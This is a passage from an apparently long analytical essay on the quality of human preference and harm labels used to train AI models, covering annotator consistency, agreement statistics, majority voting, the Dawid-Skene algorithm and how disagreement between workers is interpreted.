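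Hiring specialists still leaves problems of selection. At those prices a developer will probably buy fewer labels from fewer people, which makes the effective number of workers more important. A law degree is also a qualification test that selects for professional habits as well as knowledge. For instance, lawyers may prefer a hedged answer to a clear one, and a panel of only lawyers would share that preference without anyone noticing.

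Less information is public about these workers than about those in the early projects. In 2022 Anthropic published which platforms it had used, how it had picked workers, how much of the data came from a small share of them and how often its researchers disagreed with them. The quoted sentence about workers from the Opus 4.8 system card doesn't give a platform, a number of workers or a screening rule. Secrecy also affects the workers. The Mercor contractor who knew her employer's customer only as "the client" could follow the written criteria, but when they didn't cover a case, she couldn't rely on knowing what the designers wanted.

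Ramírez and colleagues interviewed ten experts, analysed the reporting of 171 crowdsourcing experiments and wrote a checklist of what researchers should publish. It draws on six groups of facts: who commissioned the task, the experimental design, the crowd, the task and its settings, the quality control, and the outcome. Earlier reviews they cite found that most papers omit information about workers' qualifications, the design of the task or the rules for rejecting work. Readers need these details to tell whether a high agreement rate comes from a clear question or a strict filter.

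Alignment researchers could easily publish two further details. The first is the share of labels from each worker, without names, which would let anyone calculate the effective number of workers. The second is how many applicants failed each stage of screening, and how those applicants answered. The checklist does not formally cover much of this field, because Ramírez and colleagues wrote it for experiments and left out ordinary data labelling, which produces most human feedback for training.

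## Whether one worker gives the same answer twice

A worker can pass every screening test and still have no opinion about a particular item. Because the task requires a choice, the worker picks a reply anyway, and researchers record it as a preference. They cannot tell from a single choice whether it came from a firm view, a passing thought or a guess.

Survey researchers encountered this problem long before AI developers did. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the answers were so weakly related that many people might as well have answered at random. Researchers call answers with no opinion behind them non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding a "don't know" option can change a survey's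 results a great deal.

The psychologist Paul Slovic described a less extreme case in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). People often have no existing preference, so they construct one when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. Different wording brings different considerations to mind, which is why people choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate". People also sometimes choose one option over another and then give the rejected option the higher score. A constructed preference still reflects something the person cares about, but it may not hold in another setting.

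A worker may also have a stable preference about something the researchers didn't mean to ask about, like the worker who reads "helpful" as "informative". Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks of whether a worker's answers are consistent. The table shows these checks applied to the fasting plan for the woman on insulin.

| Check | What the researchers do | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
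| Repeat the item | Show the same reply again a week later | A non-attitude |
| Reword it | Ask how "dangerous" the reply is instead of how "harmful" | A preference constructed from the wording |
| Reverse the order | Swap the positions of the plan and a safer reply | Choosing by position to save effort |
| Ask related items | Show other risky diet advice for people on medication | No coherent view of medical risk, or one that is still forming |

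The right-hand column gives only the most likely reading. A worker's answer to a repeated question could also change because of a constructed preference, a lapse of attention or a real change of mind. Rewording also needs care, because asking whether a reply is "accurate and complete" instead of "accurate" adds a second criterion. For the last check, *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes testing whether answers to related items are consistent. A worker who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Someone choosing at random passes that test 75% of the time, so researchers need many such triples.

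None of the checks reliably catches a worker who consistently misreads the question, because each one compares a worker's answers only with each other. Rewording the question might clear up the misreading, but the researchers would see only that the answer changed, not why. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing workers about how they understood the question, or looking for items that two groups answer differently even though they answer the rest alike.

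### How a weak preference looks on a repeat test

Suppose a worker leans towards reply A and picks it on 75% of occasions, each independent of the others. If $p$ is the chance of picking A, the chance of giving the same answer twice is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$$

A worker who picks A 75% of the time gives the same answer twice 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a worker who tosses a coin. The preference is still real, because if the worker answered nine times, A would win a majority about 95% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such a worker has a weak preference and that training on it can be defensible.

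The same 62.5% also fits a worker who has firm preferences on a quarter of the items and guesses on the rest, since 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. Three-quarters of this worker's labels carry no information, whereas every label from the worker with the steady lean carries some. Showing each item a third time doesn't distinguish them, because both give three identical answers 43.75% of the time. With four showings, the rates differ only slightly, at 32.0% for the worker with the steady lean and 34.4% for the one who guesses. Researchers therefore have to look at which items produce the mismatches.

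Repeats are more useful for explaining why workers disagree with one another. If 75 of 100 workers choose A, there may be two camps with firm views, or every worker may lean weakly towards A and choose it 75% of the time. One label per worker can't distinguish these cases. If asked again, workers with firm views would always give the same answer, while those with a weak leaning would do so only 62.5% of the time. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends repeat tests for subjective tasks for this reason, and one practitioner interviewed for the paper called the test "low-hanging fruit". The paper cites a count that found such tests in only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in an archive of computational linguistics. Many of those papers collected no labels, so the share among relevant papers is higher, but still tiny.

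### Different scores for similar items

Because few datasets include deliberate repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two for accidental near-repeats. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people chatted with 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which the raters did not see. For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 US workers on Prolific each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful answer from an AI assistant would be.

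Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of texts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a worker's scores. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

But both figures include differences that a good rater should produce, because similar items can still differ in quality. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs involved the same reply to the same prompt. Nearly all the others involved different replies to the same prompt, and one reply may have been better. The PRISM figure also depends heavily on which pairs count as candidates. In an appendix, the same cutoffs applied to a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs classify 54.9% of them as inconsistent.

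The 673 PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three pairs equivalent and expected workers to rate one prompt as worse in the other four. In about 106 observations from those four pairs, workers rated the prompt expected to be worse more than 15 points higher. The finer analysis counts these observations as consistent, but they make up over 40% of the 240 counted as inconsistent in the headline figure.

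### The 44 exact repeats

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only PRISM cases in which one person scored the same model's identical reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They found 44, with an average gap of 35 points. To sort them, they judged the content type, reply quality, score pattern, whether reasonable criteria could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference.

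| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political opinion, scored 63 and 85 |

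Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that these cases can't show how common instability is, because they selected only cases with different scores and left out exact repeats whose scores matched. Kirk and colleagues had earlier run a check without that selection. They also happened to find 44 cases in which one person rated duplicate replies, and the scores differed by a median of one point and a mean of 5.8. Most of these duplicates were replies to a single prompt from closely related models, and the rater saw them together. The check therefore shows how consistently people use the slider but gives little evidence of whether their opinions last.

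Some of Ghafouri and colleagues' 44 cases may also have appeared side by side. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM showed raters two replies from the same model at once, and these were occasionally identical. One of the 44 is a reply to a thank-you message that mentions the user's investments, which is unlikely to have come up word for word in two separate conversations. The rater gave it 100 and 50, and 50 is the score recorded if the rater doesn't move the slider. Four of the nine PRISM cases the paper describes include a score of exactly 50. Some raters may have noticed the duplicate, scored one copy and ignored the other.

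The categories also depend on interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 inconsistencies on generic content such as greetings as non-attitudes, largely because a greeting gives no basis for a preference. The strong link between content and category, which they take as a sign that the categories are meaningful, therefore partly results from how they classified the cases. Only four of the 44 cases concerned value-laden content, where they expect the problem to matter most, and random scores for greetings probably do a trained model little harm.

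### The reworded prompts

PluriHarms provides better evidence, because every worker rated the same three pairs of equivalent prompts. A worker's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average ratings | Workers more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
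| Finding weaknesses in an app by reverse-engineering it | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Unsafe operation of a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

In the most striking case, one worker gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. The first prompt asked how to override the reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and the second asked how to maximise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues treat these as the same dangerous request in different words. However, a reader could reasonably see the first as sabotage and the second as reckless engineering, and workers rated the second 15 points lower on average. Some close pairs may also have been written to differ in harm, because Li and colleagues had used an AI model to write eleven versions of each original prompt at rising levels of harm and allowed up to two versions of each into the dataset.

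The app prompts are stronger evidence. Workers rated them almost equally harmful on average, yet more than a fifth of workers gave ratings that differed by over 30 points. In the four pairs where one prompt was worse, 7.9% of answers rated the worse prompt clearly less harmful. One worker gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. That may be a non-attitude, or the worker may have misread the scale.

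Ghafouri and colleagues added a survey of 15 people with two reworded pairs of harm prompts. The average rating moved by 17.7 points between wordings, but only two participants (about 13%) changed any rating by 15 points or more. Both results can be true only if nearly everyone else's ratings moved by just under 15 points, so the survey adds little evidence.

Careless work could instead explain all these gaps. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among workers who passed attention checks and rated the unambiguous items sensibly. But workers can pass the checks and still have occasional lapses. A worker who stops reading on 5% of items would pass all three PluriHarms checks 86% of the time, and about 10% of that worker's pairs would include a lapse. The Goldman Sachs pair is better evidence against carelessness. Random ratings would usually have landed more than 30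 points from that pair's average of 6, but only 5% of workers had gaps that large. Lapses at that rate can't explain the 22% on the app prompts, unless workers skim technical prompts more than simple ones.

### The 13-point gap and the flipped labels

Ghafouri and colleagues also split the PluriHarms workers at the median level of inconsistency and found that the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Across workers, inconsistency and average harm rating had a correlation of −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent answers lower a dataset's overall harm ratings instead of cancelling out.

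Here, however, "inconsistency" doesn't mean changing an answer to a repeated or reworded item. Three language models assigned the prompts to themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each worker and each theme with at least five rated prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues then calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the worker's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally large random sets of that worker's ratings}}$$

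A ratio near 1 suggests that a worker has weak or no preferences, because the worker's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated topics. Most workers averaged below 1.

This ratio can make a careful reader look inconsistent, because PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and serious prompts. Suppose a worker rates five self-harm prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as they become more dangerous. The variance is 800, and if random sets of the worker's ratings also have an average variance of 800, the ratio is 1. Another worker who rates all five at about 90 gets a ratio near zero and counts as highly consistent. That worker also has the higher average rating. Part of the 13-point gap may therefore come from people who treat anything touching on self-harm as grave, so the gap doesn't show that the permissive ratings were mistaken.

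Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that filtering out inconsistent workers flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. In the underlying simulation, they repeatedly drew five workers per prompt and called a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11. The 18.6% seems to combine both comparisons, since 28 of 150 prompts is 18.7%, while 17 of 150 is 11.3%. It could refer to the 17 alone if the simulation used only about 91 prompts.

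Both percentages are probably higher than they would be for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues aimed for 84% of their prompts to come from the middle five of the eleven harm levels, where a small shift can change the majority. Drawing from a random half of the workers would have shown how many labels flip just because the pool is smaller. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting workers would improve a reward model.

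Ghafouri and colleagues also respond to the objection that statistical models can account for unstable answers, for instance by estimating a separate error rate for each worker and item. They agree that such models exist but argue that the remedy should depend on the cause, with researchers discarding non-attitudes, improving questions that produce constructed preferences, and keeping real differences of opinion. The two workers with a match rate of 62.5% support this argument, since a model given only their match rates would treat them as equally reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues add that noise models work poorly when errors lean towards permissive ratings. That reply is weaker, because the evidence that errors lean this way comes from the ratio of variances.

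### Deliberate repeats and their cost

Studies that repeat items on purpose avoid most of these difficulties, though they are small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on how an assistant should use what it remembers about a user, ten people returned after three days and judged the same pairs of replies without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If every comparison were equally close, people who picked their favoured reply 80% of the time would match their earlier choices at this rate. Their actual preferences may be somewhat stronger, because they could also answer "about the same", which gave their two answers another way to differ.

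Consistency was low where people had called one reply only "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" comparisons. This makes the test cleaner, but filtering training data the same way would be riskier. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model got worse when they discarded labels that workers had marked with low confidence.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then showed them some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. Every repeat was within one point of the original rating. Random ratings spread evenly over the scale would be that close 52% of the time, but would be unlikely to be that close on every repeat. Different people agreed much less, scoring 0.33 for similarity of meaning on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement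 and 0 is chance agreement. The raters seem to have had stable but different ideas of what makes two texts similar in meaning.

*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) found nearly the opposite. Two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their new scores correlated at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores, but at 0.68 with each other's, far higher than in the first round. The annotators had probably moved towards a shared understanding of the scale. Low consistency over time can therefore reflect learning, and a repeat test alone would have made these annotators look unreliable. For *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person repeated a more factual task, sorting news articles by topic, and reached an alpha of about 0.80 with their own earlier labels.

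A basic repeat test is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate the cost for a project in which five workers each label 2,000 items at 50 cents a label. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 labels, or $250 on a budget of $5,000. They advise placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, so that workers don't simply remember their answer, and using a separate session where possible.

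Li and colleagues paid workers $15 an hour for PluriHarms, and the median worker took 65 minutes, including a long questionnaire. Having all 100 workers rate 15 of the prompts again would have taken each of them at most about six and a half minutes and cost roughly $160 in wages. Specialists cost far more. Twenty repeat comparisons by a lawyer would cost about $1,340, at the $67 per comparison estimated earlier.

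Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per worker. That is enough to estimate consistency across a large workforce, but too few to judge one person. Someone guessing at random would match their earlier answers on 13 or more of 20 repeats about 13% of the time, and could be mistaken for someone with a weak preference. With 100 repeats, the number per worker in their costed example, a guesser would reach the equivalent score of 63 less than 1% of the time.

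## Agreement between workers and the combining of their answers

Since few projects repeat items, papers usually judge their labels by how often different workers agree. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two workers give the same label. But workers who guess also agree on some items, and how many depends on the task. As Artstein and Poesio note in their survey of agreement measures, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, two people guessing between two options agree half the time, and between three options only a third of the time. Chance agreement also rises when one label is much more common than the others. If two workers each call 95% of replies safe and pick those replies at random, they agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

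### Correcting for chance

The usual correction asks how much of the agreement beyond chance the workers achieved. If $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Anthropic's researchers and workers agreed on about 63% of two-way choices. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.26, meaning they reached about a quarter of the possible agreement beyond chance. When one label is rare, kappa mostly reflects agreement on that label. For example, if two workers both flag the same 3% of replies as harmful and each flags another 2% alone, they agree on 96% of replies but have a kappa of only 0.58.

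The common measures differ mainly in how they calculate chance agreement.

| Measure | Source of the chance figure | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | No correction | Rough checks within one task |
| Cohen's kappa | Each worker's own mix of labels | Two workers sorting the same items into categories |
| Fleiss' kappa | All workers' labels pooled | Several workers, categories, and the same number of labels on every item |
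| Krippendorff's alpha | All labels pooled, with an adjustment for small samples | Any number of workers, gaps in the data, and categories, ranks or numerical scores |

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. Meg and Owen each label ten items 0 or 1, and they agree on six. Meg gives eight 0s and Owen gives six, so Cohen's chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 and kappa is 0.09. Fleiss' method pools the twenty labels, 70% of which are 0s. Chance agreement is then 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and kappa is 0.05. Alpha uses disagreement instead:

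$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Meg and Owen disagree on 40% of items. Two labels drawn at random from their twenty would differ 44.2% of the time, so alpha is 0.095. Whichever measure we use, their 60% agreement is barely better than chance.

Alpha can also treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones, which suits harm ratings. In another of Krippendorff's examples, the same ratings from four people have an alpha of 0.74 when the values are treated as unrelated categories and 0.85 when they are treated as points on a numerical scale, because most of the disagreements are between neighbouring values. To interpret a reported alpha, readers therefore need to know which version the paper used.

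*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) reserves Fleiss' kappa for studies in which every worker labels every item. The formula doesn't require this. It uses only the number of votes for each category on each item, so different workers can label different items, as they usually do in crowd work.

There is no accepted standard for a good agreement score. Krippendorff treats 0.8 as a minimum for serious purposes, while many medical researchers accept anything above 0.4. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of threshold "little more than a black art". Preference data falls below both thresholds in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which reports kappas of 0.27 and 0.39 for two public datasets of comparisons between chatbot replies. The version of kappa it uses gives partial credit for near misses.

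Low agreement may matter less for training than it seems. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations in which agreement scores poorly predicted how well a model learned from the labels. Even many random errors did little harm because they contained no pattern to learn, while errors with a pattern did harm even when agreement was high. But Artstein and Poesio add that a model can learn a meaningless distinction well, so researchers still need evidence that the labels capture something real. In a later chapter, Artstein recommends using agreement studies to explore the data rather than just to accept or reject a set of labels, since one overall score can hide large differences between items and between workers.

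### What a majority vote adds

Suppose each comparison has a right answer, and two workers are equally accurate and make independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each is right with probability $p$,

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.63$$

which gives $p \approx 0.755$. (The equation has a second solution, 0.245, because two people who are usually wrong agree just as often.) If workers are right 75.5% of the time, a majority of three is right about 85% of the time, a majority of five about 90% and a majority of eleven about 97%. Five mediocre judges can therefore supply a fairly good label, at five times the price.

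This depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose that in a fifth of the comparisons the worse reply has an authoritative tone that misleads people, so each worker has a 75.5% chance of choosing it. In the other four-fifths, each worker has a 75.5% chance of choosing the better reply. Two workers still agree 63% of the time on both kinds of comparison, so researchers can't detect the problem from the agreement rate. But a single worker is now right only 65% of the time, and a majority of five 74%. The majority can't be right more than 80% of the time with any number of workers, because a bigger panel is more likely to choose wrongly on the misleading fifth. A panel of judges in a debate experiment is limited in the same way if one debater's trick works on most of them.

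### The reliability of an average

When workers give scores instead of votes, researchers can average them. If $R_1$ is the reliability of one worker's scores, usually estimated as the correlation between two workers who rate the same items, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over $k$ workers:

$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, applied it to 1,600 machine-written summaries that five crowd workers had each scored from 1 to 5. For coherence, single-rater reliability was 0.493, so the average of five had a reliability of

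$$R_5 = \frac{5 \times 0.493}{1 + 4 \times 0.493} = 0.83$$

A reliability of 0.83 for five workers means that if five more workers from the same pool scored the summaries, their averages should correlate at about 0.83 with those of the first five. Ten workers per summary would raise the reliability to 0.91, and twenty to 0.95. Even a perfect predictor of the pool's underlying opinion would be expected to correlate with the workers' averages at no more than the square root of the reliability, which is 0.91 for five workers. A model that reaches 0.85 is therefore closer to the limit than a comparison with 1.0 would suggest.

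The formula treats everything that workers have in common, including a shared misreading, as part of what the researchers want to measure. Narayanan's five workers were reliable by this test even though their averages were almost unrelated to experts' averages.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Majority votes and simple averages give every worker equal weight. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published an algorithm that estimates how accurate each worker is and which labels are right, without any gold labels. It alternates between the two estimates, using each to improve the other.

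In this invented example, five workers label seven chatbot replies as harmful (H) or safe (S).

| Reply | Ana | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eve | Votes for H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | H | S | S | S | 2 |
| 2 | H | H | S | H | H | 4 |
| 3 | H | H | H | S | H | 4 |
| 4 | H | H | H | H | S | 4 |
| 5 | S | S | H | S | S | 1 |
| 6 | S | S | S | H | S | 1 |
| 7 | S | S | S | S | H | 1 |

1. The algorithm starts with the vote shares as probabilities. Reply 1 has a 40% chance of being harmful, replies 2 to 4 have 80%, and replies 5 to 7 have 20%. These add up to 3.4 harmful replies and 3.6 safe ones.
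2. It estimates each worker's error rates, counting every reply as partly harmful and partly safe. Ana said H for replies 1 to 4, whose probabilities add up to 2.8, so she catches 2.8 / 3.4 = 82% of harmful replies. She also labels 67% of safe replies correctly. Ben's figures are the same. Cal, Dee and Eve each catch 53% of harmful replies and label 67% of safe ones correctly.
3. It recalculates the probabilities from these error rates. For reply 1, the calculation for "harmful" multiplies the share of harmful replies by the chance that Ana and Ben catch one and that the other three miss it: (3.4 / 7) × 0.82² × 0.47³ ≈ 0.034. The same calculation for "safe" gives (3.6 / 7) × 0.33² × 0.67³ ≈ 0.017. The chance that reply 1 is harmful is therefore 0.034 / (0.034 + 0.017), or about 67%.
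4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle. Reply 1 rises to 92% in the next round and then approaches 100%.

The result overturns the 3–2 vote on reply 1. Ana's and Ben's labels count for more there because they were always in the majority on the other six replies, while Cal, Dee and Eve were each outvoted twice. In the final estimate, Ana and Ben make no errors, but seven replies are too few to support that conclusion. With real data, the algorithm needs many labels from each worker.

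The algorithm also relies on three assumptions. Each item must have one right label. Workers' errors must be independent once we know that label, so if Cal misses a harmful reply, Dee is no more likely to miss it. And each worker's error rates must stay the same from item to item, so items can't vary in difficulty and workers can't have bad days. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a rater's state during the work is a source of variation separate from the rater's background or opinions. A worker who is careful in the morning and exhausted by evening has two sets of error rates, but the algorithm would estimate a single set somewhere in between.

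If most workers share a mistake, the algorithm makes matters worse. Suppose Cal, Dee and Eve all take "harmful" to mean "rude", while Ana and Ben understand it properly. They label eight replies: two that are harmful and rude, two that are neither, two that are harmful but polite, and two that are safe but rude. A harmful but polite reply gets two votes out of five, so the algorithm starts by giving it a 40% probability of being harmful. After one round, the probability falls to 8%. When the estimates stop changing, the three who misread the question have estimated error rates of zero, and Ana and Ben have rates of 50%, the same as if they had guessed at random. A majority vote would have produced the same wrong labels, but it wouldn't have produced error rates that could lead researchers to remove the only two workers who understood the task.

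Gold labels can prevent this if they are correct and the algorithm starts from them. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-labelled items this way, though the "workers" whose errors it estimated were two language models.

### Weighting preference training by reliability

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the algorithm to preference comparisons. They object that standard training treats a 3–2 vote exactly like a 5–0 vote. Their method first estimates whether reply A is better, reply B is better or the two are tied, and drops the probable ties. It then gives each remaining comparison a weight. If $H$ is the entropy of the votes, a measure of how evenly they split after counting reliable workers more heavily, the weight is

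$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh(1-H)\right)$$

A unanimous vote has $H = 0$ and a weight of 0.88. If five equally reliable workers split 3–2, $H$ is 0.97 and the weight is 0.51, which is still more than half the weight of a unanimous vote.

Huang and colleagues trained two open models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on the same two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons from 227 workers, some of them experts, and HelpSteer2 has 11,824. Across three training methods and three benchmark scores, the new method raised 32 of 36 results and lowered four. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant. In a typical case, the Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gain was on HelpSteer2, where one training method had cut a model's win rate on another benchmark from 31.6% to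 12.3%. With the new method, the win rate was 25.6%, still lower than before any of this training.

The gains probably do not come from knowing which workers to trust. When Huang and colleagues kept the majority labels and added only the weights, the Arena-Hard score was 42.5%, below the 43.7% from standard training. Using the estimated labels without the weights gave 45.4%. One difference between the two sets of labels is that the estimated ones include far more ties (29% instead of 12% on MultiPref, and 32% instead of 12% on HelpSteer2), all of which the method drops. Simply removing the comparisons workers said they were least confident about gave 45.2%, about half of the full improvement.

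The same doubt applies to HelpSteer2, because it doesn't identify its workers. Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as if it were a person, which gave them six "workers", and the method still helped. They argue that the six positions show different rating habits. Another explanation is that most of the improvement comes from discarding contested comparisons, whoever supplied the labels. Dropping the same number of comparisons at random would show how much of the improvement depends on which ones are dropped. *RA-DPO* (2026), a similar method for detecting sexism, includes random subsets of matching size for this purpose. Both of Huang and colleagues' benchmarks also use language models as judges, so the results don't show that people prefer the new models.

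### Whether disagreement is noise

Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has a true preference behind the votes, though they describe it as a statistical device, not an objectively correct answer. Many researchers now reject that assumption for subjective tasks. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) traces the dispute through earlier work, including a study in which raters judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings, and noise alone could not explain it. The most committed critics want to preserve every worker's perspective, even on less subjective tasks.

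Kraus and Kroll take a middle position, in which whether disagreement is an error depends on the task. If workers count how often the name "Susan" appears in a document and their counts differ, someone has made a mistake. If they identify sexist or political language, they have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and their differences are worth recording. Labelling the contents of a photograph falls between the two. Kraus and Kroll also criticise the view that every answer to a subjective question is equally valid, since people misread subjective questions too.

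They retell a cautionary story about researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers got high agreement by focusing on detailed rules that coders could apply consistently, but the resulting scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have agreed with.

Disagreement can come from ambiguous items, unclear instructions or real differences of value, and each should produce a different pattern of answers. An ambiguous item should divide people however researchers ask about it. Clarifying unclear instructions should reduce disagreement, as detailed guidelines did in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. People who differ in their values should split the same way across many related items, and again when retested.

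In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested whether disagreement comes from ambiguous items. They had 33 people from a graduate computer science course, not crowd workers, judge 720 conversations from the Anthropic data. Two people judged each conversation in two formats at different times, once by scoring each reply from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between the two replies. Overall agreement was similar in both formats, which counts against the common belief that comparisons give cleaner data than scores. But people often disagreed on different items in each format. The sizes of the disagreements correlated at only 0.2, and the sets of highly contested items had an overlap of 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. They conclude that very few items are ambiguous in themselves, and that disagreement depends more on how researchers set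 up the task.

Two judges per item are too few to support that conclusion. Suppose the same items were ambiguous in both formats, and each had a 50% chance of dividing its two judges. Only half of the items that divided the judges in one format would then divide them in the other. If the chance were 25%, only a quarter would, which matches the observed overlap of 0.25. People also change their answers over time. Their choices matched their own scores from the other format 60% of the time, but people in the assistant-memory study matched their own earlier choices only 68% of the time with no change of format, so format may explain only part of the mismatch. The instructions also left "quality" undefined on purpose, so some of the disagreement probably came from people judging different things.

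Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement in the replies. They called a comparison diverging if workers disagreed about which reply was better and at least one of them felt strongly. This applied to 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. After listing ten causes, three of the researchers read 50 diverging comparisons from each dataset and marked every cause that seemed to apply.

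| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reply | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request from the user | 20% | 22% |
| Matters of taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift and got two replies, one of 356 words and one of 53. Sensible people could disagree about which reply was better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than workers' mistakes. Huang and colleagues treat the same data in roughly the opposite way.

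The evidence that differences in taste cause disagreement is suggestive, but the researchers inferred the causes from the replies and did not ask the workers. They also coded only the comparisons on which workers disagreed. Replies often differ in length even when everyone agrees on the better one, so without data on those cases we can't tell how often length caused the disagreement. A split vote also doesn't show that any worker has a firm preference, since four workers choosing between two replies by coin toss would split 87.5% of the time.

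Following the same people across many items gives better evidence that some disagreement lasts. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides the variation in a set of labels into the difficulty of items, the stable tendencies of individual workers, and patterns in which particular people consistently agree or differ. In its case study, item difficulty explained some of the disagreement, but the other two also contributed a great deal. A worker's consistent misreading would also count as a stable tendency, so the method can't show that the differences come from workers' values.

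### Keeping the split

If six out of ten workers call a reply harmful, researchers can record that 60% share instead of the single label "harmful" and train a model to predict it. They then test the model by comparing its predicted distribution with the workers' distribution, using measures such as cross-entropy or Jensen-Shannon divergence, rather than by counting how often it picks the majority label.

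The main cost of measuring how workers split on an item is paying for enough labels. If 60% of the population would choose an answer, an estimate from five workers is typically off by about 22 percentage points, and one from fifty workers by about 7. At 50 cents a label, labeling 10,000 items once each costs $5,000, and labeling them fifty times each costs $250,000. Careless answers also distort the measured split. If a fifth of workers guess at random between two answers, a population that divides 90–10 will appear to divide 82–18.

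To avoid paying for many labels on every item, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on past disagreements between workers to predict new ones. One version gives each reply an average score and a spread, instead of a single number. Another predicts how many workers would give the reply each score from 1 to 5.

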